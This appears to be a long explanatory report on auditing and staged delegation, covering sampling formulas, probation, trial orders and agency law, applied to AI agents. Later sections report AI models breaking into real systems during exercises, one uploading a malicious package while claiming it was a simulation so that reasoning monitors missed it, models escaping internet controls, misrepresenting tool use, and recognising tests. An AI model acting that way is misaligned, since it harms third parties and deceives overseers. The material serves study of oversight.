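
If 5% of the boxes are wrong, opening 59 gives the bank a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong box. If 1% are wrong, it has to open 299 for the same chance. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives roughly the number of boxes to open. The size of the pile hardly matters as long as it is much bigger than the sample, so 299 boxes would also be enough for a pile of ten million.

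This assumes that whoever opens a wrong box recognises the mistake. If the examiner notices only a share d of the errors they look at, the formula becomes

1 − (1−pd)^n

Reviewers first spotted the missing quantity check in the holiday program about 20% of the time. If d is also 20% and p is 1%, the bank must open about 1,500 boxes. If it stops at 299 and this examiner reports no errors, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than 5% of the boxes are wrong.

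Even 1,500 may be too few, because the formula assumes that every wrong box is a fresh chance to notice the problem, which is often untrue of misunderstandings. Suppose one examiner in five knows that old tax papers matter, and the other four would overlook them every time. A single examiner picked at random has at most a 20% chance of finding the error, even if they open all million boxes. With five examiners, the chance that at least one knows about tax papers is 67%, so the bank would gain more from adding examiners than from adding boxes.

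An audit also corrects very little by itself. If 1% of the boxes are wrong, the pile contains 10,000 wrong boxes, and a sample of 299 contains only about three of them. The bank benefits by learning that the contractor has misread the job, because it can then have the whole pile sorted again, as long as the boxes haven't been shredded yet.

### Choosing the sample

The formula works only for random samples. Auditors with limited time often check the items they think are most likely to contain errors, such as unusual payments or figures that depend on judgement. This risk-based approach finds more errors for the same effort if the auditor is right about what is risky, but it can't show how common errors are in the rest of the work.

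Monetary-unit sampling gives every dollar, rather than every item, the same chance of selection. To check invoices that total $1 million, an auditor might pick a random dollar among the first 20,000, then every 20,000th dollar after it, and examine the invoices that contain those dollars. An invoice for $40,000 is certain to be examined, while one for $500 has a 2.5% chance.

The method suits auditors looking for large overstatements, but it can never select an item with a recorded value of zero. If the contractor had listed the contents of the old storage room by resale value, an auditor using this method might have checked the broken chairs but would never have opened the boxes of tax records. The contractor's mistake about what was valuable would have kept the boxes out of the sample.

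### Common misreadings and rare ones

How likely a sample is to catch an error depends on how common the error is, not how serious. Suppose a bank hires a contractor to sort a million boxes of files. If the contractor thinks the bank wants everything shredded, the first few boxes checked will probably reveal it. But if the contractor sorts ordinary files correctly and doesn't know that the bank is in a legal dispute over one closed branch, perhaps 100 boxes will be wrong, and a sample would probably miss them.

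| Share of boxes affected | Boxes to open for a 95% chance, perfect examiner | Boxes to open if the examiner notices 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 14 |
| 5% | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 150,000 |

If 100 boxes in the pile are wrong, a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of containing one. A risk-based audit that opened every box from closed branches would find the wrong ones quickly. But if the bank had known to look there, it could have warned the contractor beforehand.

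### Deterring cheats and finding mistakes

Audits can reduce harm by deterring people who would otherwise cheat, or by finding errors that somebody can then correct. Even rare audits can deter cheating. If a contractor could save $100 by cheating on a job and would pay $5,000 if caught, auditing one job in 40 makes the expected penalty $125, which is more than the contractor would save. But the same audits would miss at least 39 of every 40 honest mistakes.

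*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether the threat of an audit deters corruption in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Officials in some villages, chosen at random, learned before construction began that government auditors were certain to inspect their project. The usual chance was about 4%. Olken's engineers later dug core samples from the roads to estimate how much material the builders had used. They also checked local prices and wages, and compared the likely cost with what each village claimed to have spent.

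On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. The promise of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, which is a large effect in a place where the auditors might have taken bribes. Most of the reduction probably came from deterrence, since the auditors' findings were nearly all about procedure and rarely proved theft. Olken thinks this may help explain why almost 20% of spending was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. Officials in those villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, perhaps because that was a safer way to profit.

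The announcement could not have deterred theft by an official who had only misunderstood the road's design, but it might have made that official double-check the plans. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less blindly on automation. But double-checking helps only if the plans contain the information that the official misunderstood.

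### What audits find in practice

There seems to be no good estimate of how often audits catch honest misunderstandings. The nearest evidence comes from financial auditing, but the best-known figures there measure other things.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American public companies and inspects a selection of their audits. In its 2025 inspections, it found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits it checked at the four largest firms, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023 (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). The rates at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%. Separate inspections found faults in 66% of audits of brokerage firms (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

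A serious deficiency means that the auditor approved a company's accounts or financial controls without enough evidence. The accounts may still have been correct. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 13% of the 312 audits they examined at the six large firms, but identified only one restatement of a company's accounts. These rates aren't representative of all audits, because the PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects based on risk.

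The recent improvement may partly reflect a more lenient regulator. As in Edmondson's hospital units, the count of problems may depend partly on how hard people looked. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) notes that the government had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%, not 8%. The post suggests that the large firms may have persuaded the board to drop some findings, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process. Ernst & Young, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

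*Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 cases of fraud by organisations' own staff. Outside auditors were the first to detect only 2% of the cases, although 83% of the victims had outside audits of their accounts. Internal auditors found 15%, and tips revealed 43%. More than half of the tips came from employees.

The survey covers only discovered frauds and counts only whoever found each one first, so the 2% doesn't mean that outside auditors miss 98% of frauds. Outside auditors also look mainly for errors large enough to mislead investors, and the median fraud cost $104,000. The median cost of the frauds they found first was more than three times as high.

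Tips probably work less well for misunderstandings than for fraud. An employee who sees a payment to a company that doesn't exist knows that something is wrong, but one who sees old papers being shredded may not. Organisations that used surprise inspections found frauds after a median of 8 months, compared with 16 months for the others, though those organisations may also have been better run. Any advantage from surprise should be smaller for misunderstandings, because a thief might hide evidence before a scheduled inspection, while an honest agent sees no reason to.

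*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in the wake of the 2001 Enron scandal, its former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them closely. The paper compares how often frauds that began before the scandal were exposed at these companies and at companies with other auditors. If fraud was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it, dividing the rate at the other companies by the rate at former Andersen clients gives the share of fraud that is normally detected. For example, if frauds were exposed at 1% of the other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, that share would be one in three.

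The best estimate was that one in three frauds is normally detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The true rate is probably lower, because even intense scrutiny misses some frauds. If such scrutiny exposed 80% of frauds, the normal detection rate would be about 26%.

This estimate covers discovery by anyone, including journalists and regulators, and the cases are alleged frauds that companies settled out of court. Honest misunderstandings could be easier to find, because nobody forges documents to hide them, or harder, because nobody feels guilty enough to confess or suspicious enough to investigate.

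### Searching every record

An AI agent usually leaves a written log of its actions. A computer can search the whole log, so the principal doesn't have to rely on a sample. In 2026 Anthropic searched for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

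Anthropic (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found three incidents. It missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed these in August while gathering records for outside investigators, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged and found the same four incidents but nothing else as serious.

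Random sampling would have been a very poor way to find the four incidents, which involved seven runs. If each run left one transcript, Anthropic would have had to read roughly 170 million randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven.

A search that covers every record can still fail to detect some of the bad ones. If the first scan flags 80% of the bad transcripts and the second reader recognises 80% of those, the search misses 36% of the bad transcripts. Anthropic's search found the four known incidents again, but this is only weak evidence that it did better than that. A search with a 50% chance of finding each incident would find all four about 6% of the time, and the staff who designed Anthropic's search already knew about the incidents.

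A misunderstanding, unlike internet access, may leave no signs that a simple program can find. If the contractor's log reads "eleven boxes of old paper: tip", a search for "tax" won't find the entry.

An agent's explanation can also mislead the examiner. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic later tested new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed this incident because they accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

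Anthropic doubts that the model was simply mistaken. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But other copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. An examiner may therefore do better to judge an agent's actions before reading its reasons for them.

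### Testing whether people understand the work

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed auditing the people in charge of AI-written work as well as the work itself. Their "comprehension audits" are for companies that use AI to do AI research. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and studies it without telling the team. The auditor then calls the team to a meeting at short notice and asks them to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may not use AI to produce the answers.

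At least one person must understand each important part. If nobody does, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that they understand it. Individuals face no punishment, which should make it easier to admit what they don't know.

The proposal uses the same sampling formula. If teams would fail 25% of audits, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. These numbers are right only if the auditor recognises every team that doesn't understand its work. If the auditor recognised only half of them, the 25% case would require 35 audits instead of 17.

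Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects at 224 organisations to see whether human attention is declining. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, but the share they reviewed from accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter with automated tools fell from about 50% to below 30%.

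Regular contributors were typically submitting nearly three times as much code as before, so the total number of comments may not have fallen. That would match what happened at the software company, where reviewers commented on about as many changes as before and approved the rest. Cleaner code also needs fewer comments, and a reviewer may ask an AI to explain a change instead of asking its author. Public projects may also differ from the private work of leading AI companies, where nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit.

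One advantage of auditing a sample is that the auditor can catch a misunderstanding without knowing what the error is. If an auditor had asked a manager two months into the job what was in the eleven boxes, the manager couldn't have answered, and that would have been reason enough to keep the van from leaving. But the auditor would still have had to choose to ask about those boxes, out of everything in the room.

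## Widening an agent's authority in stages

The bank can hand over the files of one small branch first, check the shredding pile, and release the rest of the warehouse only if the pile looks right. That way it doesn't have to guess in advance which of its million boxes to ask about. Many organisations widen an agent's authority in stages like this, but they check for different things.

| Form | What the principal observes | What triggers the next step |
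|---|---|---|
| Probation | Attendance and work over a fixed period | The period ends and the employer hasn't dismissed the worker |
| Spending limits | How the agent has used smaller budgets | Promotion to a higher rank |
| Supervised medical practice | A junior doctor performing one particular activity | A supervisor judges that the doctor needs less supervision for it |
| Small first contract | The price, quality and delivery of a trial order | The buyer is satisfied |

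Probation is probably the weakest of these safeguards against misunderstanding, because a worker's position becomes secure unless somebody objects, even if the worker has made a mistake that nobody has noticed.

Medical training divides the job into *entrustable professional activities*. *Entrustability levels of general internal medicine residents* (Dehghani Poudeh, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2021) defines these as activities that a health professional can perform without direct supervision in a defined environment. In one version for students, supervisors chose one of five levels of trust for each activity. At the lowest, they didn't trust the student to do it at all. At the third, the student worked under indirect supervision and someone double-checked every finding. At the fourth, someone checked only the key findings, and at the fifth, the student worked unsupervised.

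Spending limits are cruder, because they cap the cost of each mistake but not the number of mistakes. A firm might let a junior manager approve purchases of up to $1,000 and a director up to $100,000. A higher limit also doesn't always mean that someone has proved themselves. *The Optimal Allocation of Power in Organizations* (Carbonara, 1999) shows that a firm might give people more authority as their careers progress just to keep them motivated. In this model, young staff work hard anyway because the skills they gain will benefit them for years, while older staff need the extra authority as an incentive.

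### What a trial is worth

American companies buying from suppliers in poorer countries often begin with small orders, according to a survey cited in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999). In the paper's model, a buyer who finds a possible supplier can commit to a large project at once, run a trial first, or look for someone else. The model is about whether the supplier can do the work, but it applies equally well to whether an agent has understood the task.

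Suppose the warehouse job costs the bank 60 to set up, returns 100 if the contractor has understood it and returns nothing otherwise. The bank has no other contractor. A trial would show for certain whether the contractor has understood, but the delay would reduce the later gain by 5%.

| Chance that the contractor has understood | Value of committing at once | Value of a trial first, before its cost | Most the bank should pay for the trial |
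|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 70% | 10 | 26.6 | 16.6 |
| 95% | 35 | 36.1 | 1.1 |

The bank wouldn't hire the contractor without a trial at 50%, but at 95% the trial is hardly worth the wait. More generally, Rauch and Watson find that buyers are more likely to start small when the large project is riskier and when another partner would be expensive to find.

### Letting the agent make the first decision

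A first assignment can also reveal what the agent knows. Gautier and Paolini, in *Delegation and Information Revelation*, study an organisation that has to make two decisions that both depend on a fact only the agent knows. Suppose the right yearly budget for a department is 100 if business is quiet and 110 if it is busy. The two are equally likely, and business will be the same next year as this year. The department head knows which it is, but always wants 6 more than the right budget.

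The firm can't rely on the head to report whether business is quiet or busy. When it is quiet, the head wants 106, so they prefer a budget of 110 to one of 100 and will say that business is busy. If the firm instead lets the head set this year's budget, they will choose 106 when business is quiet and 116 when it is busy. Choosing 116 when business is quiet would give them 10 more than they want this year, in return for a slightly better budget next year. The firm can therefore tell from the head's choice whether business is quiet or busy, and set next year's budget itself.

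If the firm's loss is the square of the error, it loses 36 by handing over the first decision. It loses 50 by guessing, because the best guess of 105 is off by 5 in both years. In this kind of example, Gautier and Paolini find that handing over both decisions is never best, because the firm then bears the loss from the head's bias twice.

The department head is biased rather than mistaken. When an agent is mistaken, its first decision shows what it believes the principal wants. A sincere agent would also say this if asked, so a trial has no advantage over asking on points that the bank thinks to raise. A trial helps with assumptions that neither side thinks to mention. For example, the bank would never ask whether tax files count as rubbish, but it could see them in the rubbish pile.

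### Dishonest agents can wait for a bigger job

Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models partners who don't know whether they can trust each other. They jointly set the stakes, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. In the most efficient equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. Untrustworthy partners soon reveal themselves. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, a party with nothing to gain from long-term cooperation may be induced to cheat early, while the stakes are low.

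The stakes can't rise too steeply, though. If the second job is a hundred times bigger than the first, a thief does better to behave well on the small job and steal on the big one. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson make a similar point in *Starting Small* about a two-round game, where the stakes should be higher in the second round but not too much higher.

A contractor who sincerely believes that old paper is rubbish has no reason to wait, and will throw it out on the first job that includes any. If this belief leads them to mark 5% of the boxes wrongly and the bank checks the first 100, there is a 99.4% chance that those include at least one wrong box, and on average they would include five. The bank could then correct the instruction before the same mistake spread to the other 50,000 or so. If the examiner recognises only one wrong box in five, the chance of catching the misunderstanding falls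 to 63%.

The closest theory may be a model by Chassang (2008), in which one partner doesn't know when and how to expect the other to cooperate. At first, cooperation depends on punishments that sacrifice some of its benefits. As their shared history grows, the uninformed partner learns what to expect and they settle into routines that work better. But revealing information also requires sacrifices, so learning more isn't always worthwhile. A bank and a contractor with a comfortable routine might likewise never find out how the contractor would treat an unusual box.

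### What a clean record proves

Suppose the contractor completes 100 tasks without an error. Someone who gets 3% of tasks wrong would do this about one time in 20, so statisticians would call 3% the 95% upper bound on the contractor's error rate. After n tasks without an error, the bound is close to 3/n unless n is very small, which is the formula for audit samples rearranged.

| Tasks without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
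|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but a principal deciding whether to widen someone's authority needs to know how high it could be. If an error costs $1,000 and the bank will accept an expected loss of $10 per task, the bank needs 300 clean tasks to show that the error rate is low enough. If an error costs $100,000, it needs 30,000 clean tasks. At ten tasks a day, the contractor would take about 12 working years to complete them, and a single error would raise the bound by more than half.

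These figures are also valid only if somebody would have noticed any errors and later tasks resemble earlier ones. Staged authority tends to violate the second condition, because principals start agents on work where mistakes do little harm, and this often differs in kind from work where mistakes do serious harm. For example, a contractor could clear broken furniture from 100 rooms without revealing how they treat paper.

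Rauch and Watson point out that buyers learn more from a trial order the closer it is to what they eventually want. Hospitals partly address this problem by extending trust one activity at a time. The bank could give the contractor real files from the start but keep every box until somebody has checked it.

### What happens when the trial ends

A record can also mislead if people behave differently once the trial is over. Ichino and Riphahn's *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (2001) followed 858 white-collar workers hired by a large Italian bank between 1993 and 1995. The workers gained protection against dismissal after their twelfth week, and the number of days they were absent each week then more than doubled.

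Ichino and Riphahn found a sudden jump in absences, and its timing suggests that job protection was the cause. Absences should have risen smoothly if the workers had gradually stopped worrying about their careers or learned how much absence their colleagues tolerated. Some of the extra absences may have been reasonable, since people on probation may come to work ill.

Absence from work depends on motivation, and someone who understood the job in week 11 still understands it in week 13. But avoiding misunderstandings also takes effort, so a contractor who opens every box while the bank is watching may stop doing so once the bank stops watching.

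Medicine offers some evidence on whether supervisors' ratings predict how doctors perform alone. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* compared trainees' ratings for professionalism and communication with surveys of their patients in the first year of unsupervised practice. Doctors with better ratings also did better on every survey question about their behaviour and communication. The link with patients' health is less clear, and the paper cites a study of surgeons that found no association between ratings six months before graduation and later complications. Milestones ratings measure general competence, so they are only indirect evidence about decisions on how much supervision a doctor needs.

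Supervisors' trust decisions seem most reliable at the extremes. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance*, supervisors rated 83% to 94% of the students they trusted to work unsupervised as advanced or nearly advanced in skill, depending on the activity. But around 70% of their decisions fell at the third or fourth level of trust, where trust and skill matched less well. Of the students who needed every finding checked when writing up notes, 41% were also rated advanced or nearly advanced. Ratings also depend on which piece of work the supervisor sees. In an experiment on learner handover with 57 raters, scores for the same resident varied significantly from one video to another, while hearing good or bad reports about the resident beforehand had no overall effect.

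### How users come to trust a coding agent

People also give AI agents more freedom over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it around 750 times did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it technical context it lacked, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Many interruptions therefore probably repaired gaps in common ground.

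The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. These frequencies don't show that it asked at the right moments.

The rise in automatic approval may not be a response to a good record. At the time, the product required approval for each action by default, so some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and only later found the setting, or they may have grown tired of approving requests. Users whose agent performed badly may also have quit before their 750th session.

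The study also suggests that users didn't start again with short tasks each time a new model arrived. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and the growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. However, these aggregate figures don't show what any one person did.

### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

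Developers have begun to set formal stages of their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes three. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and the safeguards around it must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Checks before it gets there |
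|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without internet access | None, since the model starts here |
| Staff use | The internet, the company's messages, source code and internal systems | Tests of how well the model follows its developers' intentions and how easily others can monitor it |
| Public release | Many more users and kinds of task | Further safety tests, with outside testing of the most capable models and a look back at warnings from staff use |

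During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model's intentions to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on the model's behaviour, so the reviews have to establish that the model will behave well in conditions it hasn't yet encountered.

### New versions and agents that know they are on trial

A contractor who has cleared 100 rooms is still the same person when they start the next one, but the company behind an AI agent may replace the agent's model every few months, and the new model has no track record of its own.

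*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, provides some evidence on how much carries over. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use, in successive OpenAI models. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5. GPT-5.5, though newer, was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories when tested before its release.

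Defenders of staged authority can reply that developers can test a model on far more cases than any person on probation handles, before giving it any authority. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such test. The researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. They then count how often the new replies go wrong.

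The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than assuming the old rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour that had changed substantially. Its worst forecast was 21 times too low. The model used its web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, compared with a forecast of 1.7.

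Testing may also fail if the model knows it is being tested, much as the Italian bank's staff knew when their probation ended. GPT-5.2 recognised traditional tests almost every time. But it classified only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, so it apparently couldn't tell the two apart.

A sincere but mistaken agent has no reason to hide its mistake during a trial. Concealment is a worry with agents that have goals of their own, but a principal can't dismiss it by assuming the agent is sincere, because the trial is partly meant to find that out.

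Tests can also cover agents that act as well as talk. OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents, using another model to imitate the files and websites the agent would have encountered. The agent could therefore exercise simulated authority without touching a live system. A model asked to tell these simulations from real sessions did no better than chance.

Some tests unintentionally give an agent real access. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Japanese report.

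Even very large tests miss rare failures. A million replays without an error would put the upper bound on the error rate at about three in a million, but a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of turning up in such a test. OpenAI therefore still uses tests designed to provoke rare and serious failures.

Replayed conversations can also miss misunderstandings, because the user isn't there to object. If the user said "clear out the old storage room" and never mentioned the tax records in it, the new model could throw them out, and the system that grades it would have no basis for marking that as a mistake. With a real first assignment, even a small one, the work goes to someone who might know that the records mattered.

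## Contract terms and procedures that let a commitment be undone

Someone who spots a mistake can correct it only if the principal isn't already committed to it, and a contract that an agent has made with an outsider often commits the principal.

Suppose the firm's manager asks a purchasing clerk to order 200 archive boxes at $5 each. The supplier sells them in packs of ten, and the clerk orders 200 packs, so the order comes to $10,000 instead of $1,000.

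### Why the firm may have to pay

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes American case law, and courts often follow it. Under its definition, an agent has *actual authority* to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. An agent who reasonably misunderstands the principal can therefore still have authority to act. If the manager wrote "200 of the usual" and the firm usually buys packs of ten, the clerk reasonably read this as 200 packs. The firm must pay for all 2,000 boxes and probably can't recover anything from the clerk. If the manager wrote "200 boxes", the clerk should have checked the pack size and had authority to order only 20 packs.

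Even then, the firm may have to pay the supplier in full. An agent has *apparent authority* when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent has permission to act. Giving the clerk the title "purchasing officer" and paying for the clerk's earlier orders would probably be enough. The clerk's own word would not be enough, because apparent authority can never arise solely from what the supposed agent does, according to the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for American juries.

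If the supplier knew that the manager had to sign any order above $2,000, the firm could refuse this one. It could also *ratify* the order, which means accepting it afterwards as if the clerk had been allowed to place it. In *Ratification*, DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares this to an option, because the firm can wait to see whether the price of boxes rises before it decides, while the supplier may be turning other customers away. She explains that the firm must know all the material facts for its acceptance to be valid, and that a court may infer acceptance if the firm keeps the goods. The firm loses the option under American law if the supplier withdraws first, and it can't accept only the 20 packs it wanted.

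| Was the clerk's reading reasonable? | Had the firm given the supplier reason to trust the clerk's order? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Makes no difference | The firm |
| No | Yes | The firm, which can claim from the clerk |
| No | No | The supplier, which can claim from the clerk, unless the firm ratifies the order |

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who has permission to spend $100, spends $150, and owes the principal the other $50. By the same rule, the clerk could owe $9,000, though many clerks couldn't pay it.

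The law protects the supplier because the supplier can't see the manager's note. The firm chose the clerk, wrote the instruction and gave the clerk a title, so it had more chances to prevent the error. Riedl and Desai add that if principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, sellers would stop dealing with agents. DeMott writes that many agents who exceed their authority are "simply mistaken", but even a sincere mistake of this kind breaches their duty.

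### Devices that delay, end or reverse a commitment

A principal who wants to be able to back out usually has to arrange it beforehand, although statutes give consumers some rights automatically.

| Device | Rule | Typical figure | Cost to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | A consumer can return an online purchase without giving a reason | 14 days after delivery in the EU | The seller refunds the price and takes back opened goods |
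| Escrow | A neutral party holds the buyer's money until both sides meet agreed conditions | 30 to 60 days in an American house sale | The seller can't use the money or easily sell to someone else |
| Settlement delay | Money and shares change hands some time after the trade | One business day for American shares | Each side risks the other going bankrupt in between |
| Termination for convenience | A US government agency can end a contract whenever that suits the government | Payment for work done, with a reasonable profit on it | The contractor loses the profit it expected on the rest |
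| Option years | The agency buys one year of work and can extend it at agreed prices | Up to four more years | The contractor must be ready for work that may never come |
| Break clause | A tenant can end a lease early on a set date | Six months' notice for a British office | The landlord may be left with an empty building |
| Retainage | A client holds back part of each payment until the builder has finished and fixed any defects | 5–10% | The builder has to finance that part of the work |
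| Backup or version control | Someone restores an earlier copy | Deleted files often stay recoverable for 30 days | People may lose work they did on the newer copy |
| Gradual release | A company gives new software to a few users and withdraws it if it fails | The first 1–5% of users | Those users suffer the faults |

Cooling-off periods, escrow and settlement delays postpone when a deal becomes final, so they work best for errors that show up quickly. The clerk's error would show up when 200 packs arrived in the lobby. But the European cooling-off right protects consumers, not firms, and excludes goods made to order. A settlement delay is weaker still, because the trade is already binding and staff only gain time to spot a mistake and ask for help. Stock exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, but in 2012 they let most of the broker Knight Capital's mistaken trades stand.

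An exit right cancels only the part of a contract that hasn't been carried out yet. If the clerk had ordered 200 packs a month for three years, a right to leave after the first delivery would spare the firm 35 of the 36 deliveries. When nobody is paying attention, option years protect a government agency better than termination for convenience. A contract with a termination clause continues, along with any unnoticed misunderstanding, until someone ends it. With option years, the work stops unless an official decides to extend it, and that decision gives the official a reason to check what the agency has been getting.

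Retainage leaves the client with money for repairs and gives the builder a reason to come back, but it doesn't undo anything. It is useful when the repair costs less than the amount held back. If the contractor who cleared the storage room charged $400, for example, holding back 10% would leave the client with $40, which would cover little of the cost of replacing the tax records. Retainage can also be hard on builders, since 5% or 10% of the price may be more than their whole profit on the job.

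Backups and version control, which keeps every earlier version of a file, come closest to fully undoing a change. If a firm backs up its files every night, it loses at most a day's work when it restores them. Gradual release limits how far an error spreads. If a company finds a fault when 1% of its million users have the new version, the fault affects 10,000 people, and the company can keep it from reaching the rest. Rolling the software back restores the earlier program but does not undo what the faulty one did while it was running, such as sending 10,000 wrong bills.

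### When the right to cancel is worth its price

Suppose the firm wants shelves made to measure for the empty storage room. The supplier charges $10,000 for an order that can't be canceled. For a nonrefundable $500 more, the firm can cancel within two weeks and get the $10,000 back. Shelves of the wrong size are worthless to the firm.

The right to cancel is worth buying when

m × n × S > k

Here m is the chance that the agent has misread the job, n is the chance that somebody notices before the deadline, S is the saving from cancelling, and k is the extra price. If somebody would always notice, the right pays for itself when the chance of a misreading is above 500/10,000, or 5%. The table shows how this threshold changes if the firm is less likely to notice, or if it could resell the wrong shelves for $6,000 and so save only $4,000 by cancelling.

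| Chance that someone notices in time | Threshold if cancelling saves $10,000 | Threshold if cancelling saves $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 25% | 62.5% |

If the agent misreads one task in five, as assumed earlier, the right is worth $2,000 to a firm that always notices the mistake and $400 to one that notices it a fifth of the time. The second firm shouldn't pay $500 for the right, and would do better to spend the money checking the measurements.

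The manager can do this calculation using an average error rate for similar jobs and make cancellable orders the default above a certain size, much as a hospital sets triggers for calling a senior doctor.

But the supplier has to agree. If a cancellation costs it $2,000 in lost profit and wasted drawings, and 5% of customers cancel, it needs an average of $100 per order to cover the risk. The firm would pay up to $500, so a surcharge between those amounts leaves both better off on average. Once the supplier has built the shelves, cancelling costs it the same $10,000 that it saves the firm, so no surcharge can leave both better off on average. This helps explain why sellers of made-to-order goods seldom accept returns. A supplier that can't tell careful customers from careless ones may also charge everyone the price it needs to cover the careless ones, and the careful ones then stop buying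 the right to cancel.

### What a right to cancel can't repair

The right to undo a commitment is useful only if someone notices the error before the deadline. If the firm has a 10% chance of noticing each day, it will notice within three days 27% of the time, within 14 days 77% of the time and within 30 days 96% of the time. Many misunderstandings take much longer to surface. If someone deletes a scanned record by mistake, the firm might not find out until the tax office asks for it three years later, long after the copy in a 30-day backup is gone. Susan, the patient who would have preferred hormone therapy, learned of the error in a conversation with a friend after the operation.

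Some harm is permanent however quickly someone notices. If the clerk emails the firm's salary list to a competitor, deleting the message won't make the competitor forget what it said. Compensation for an injury may pay for care without restoring the person's health. Trust is also hard to restore, and a supplier that has taken back three mistaken orders may refuse a fourth even if the firm paid every cancellation fee. In these cases *r*, the share of the harm that the principal can still undo in the earlier formula for expected loss, is close to zero. The principal can then lower the loss only through fewer misreadings, better questions or better review.

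### What AI agents do that people can restore

Much of what AI agents do today is unusually easy to reverse. A coding agent usually works on files under version control, where one command restores the previous version, while a builder who knocks down the wrong wall may need weeks to replace it. A developer can also have the agent try a change on a copy of the system and discard the copy if the result is wrong, an option few human trades have cheaply.

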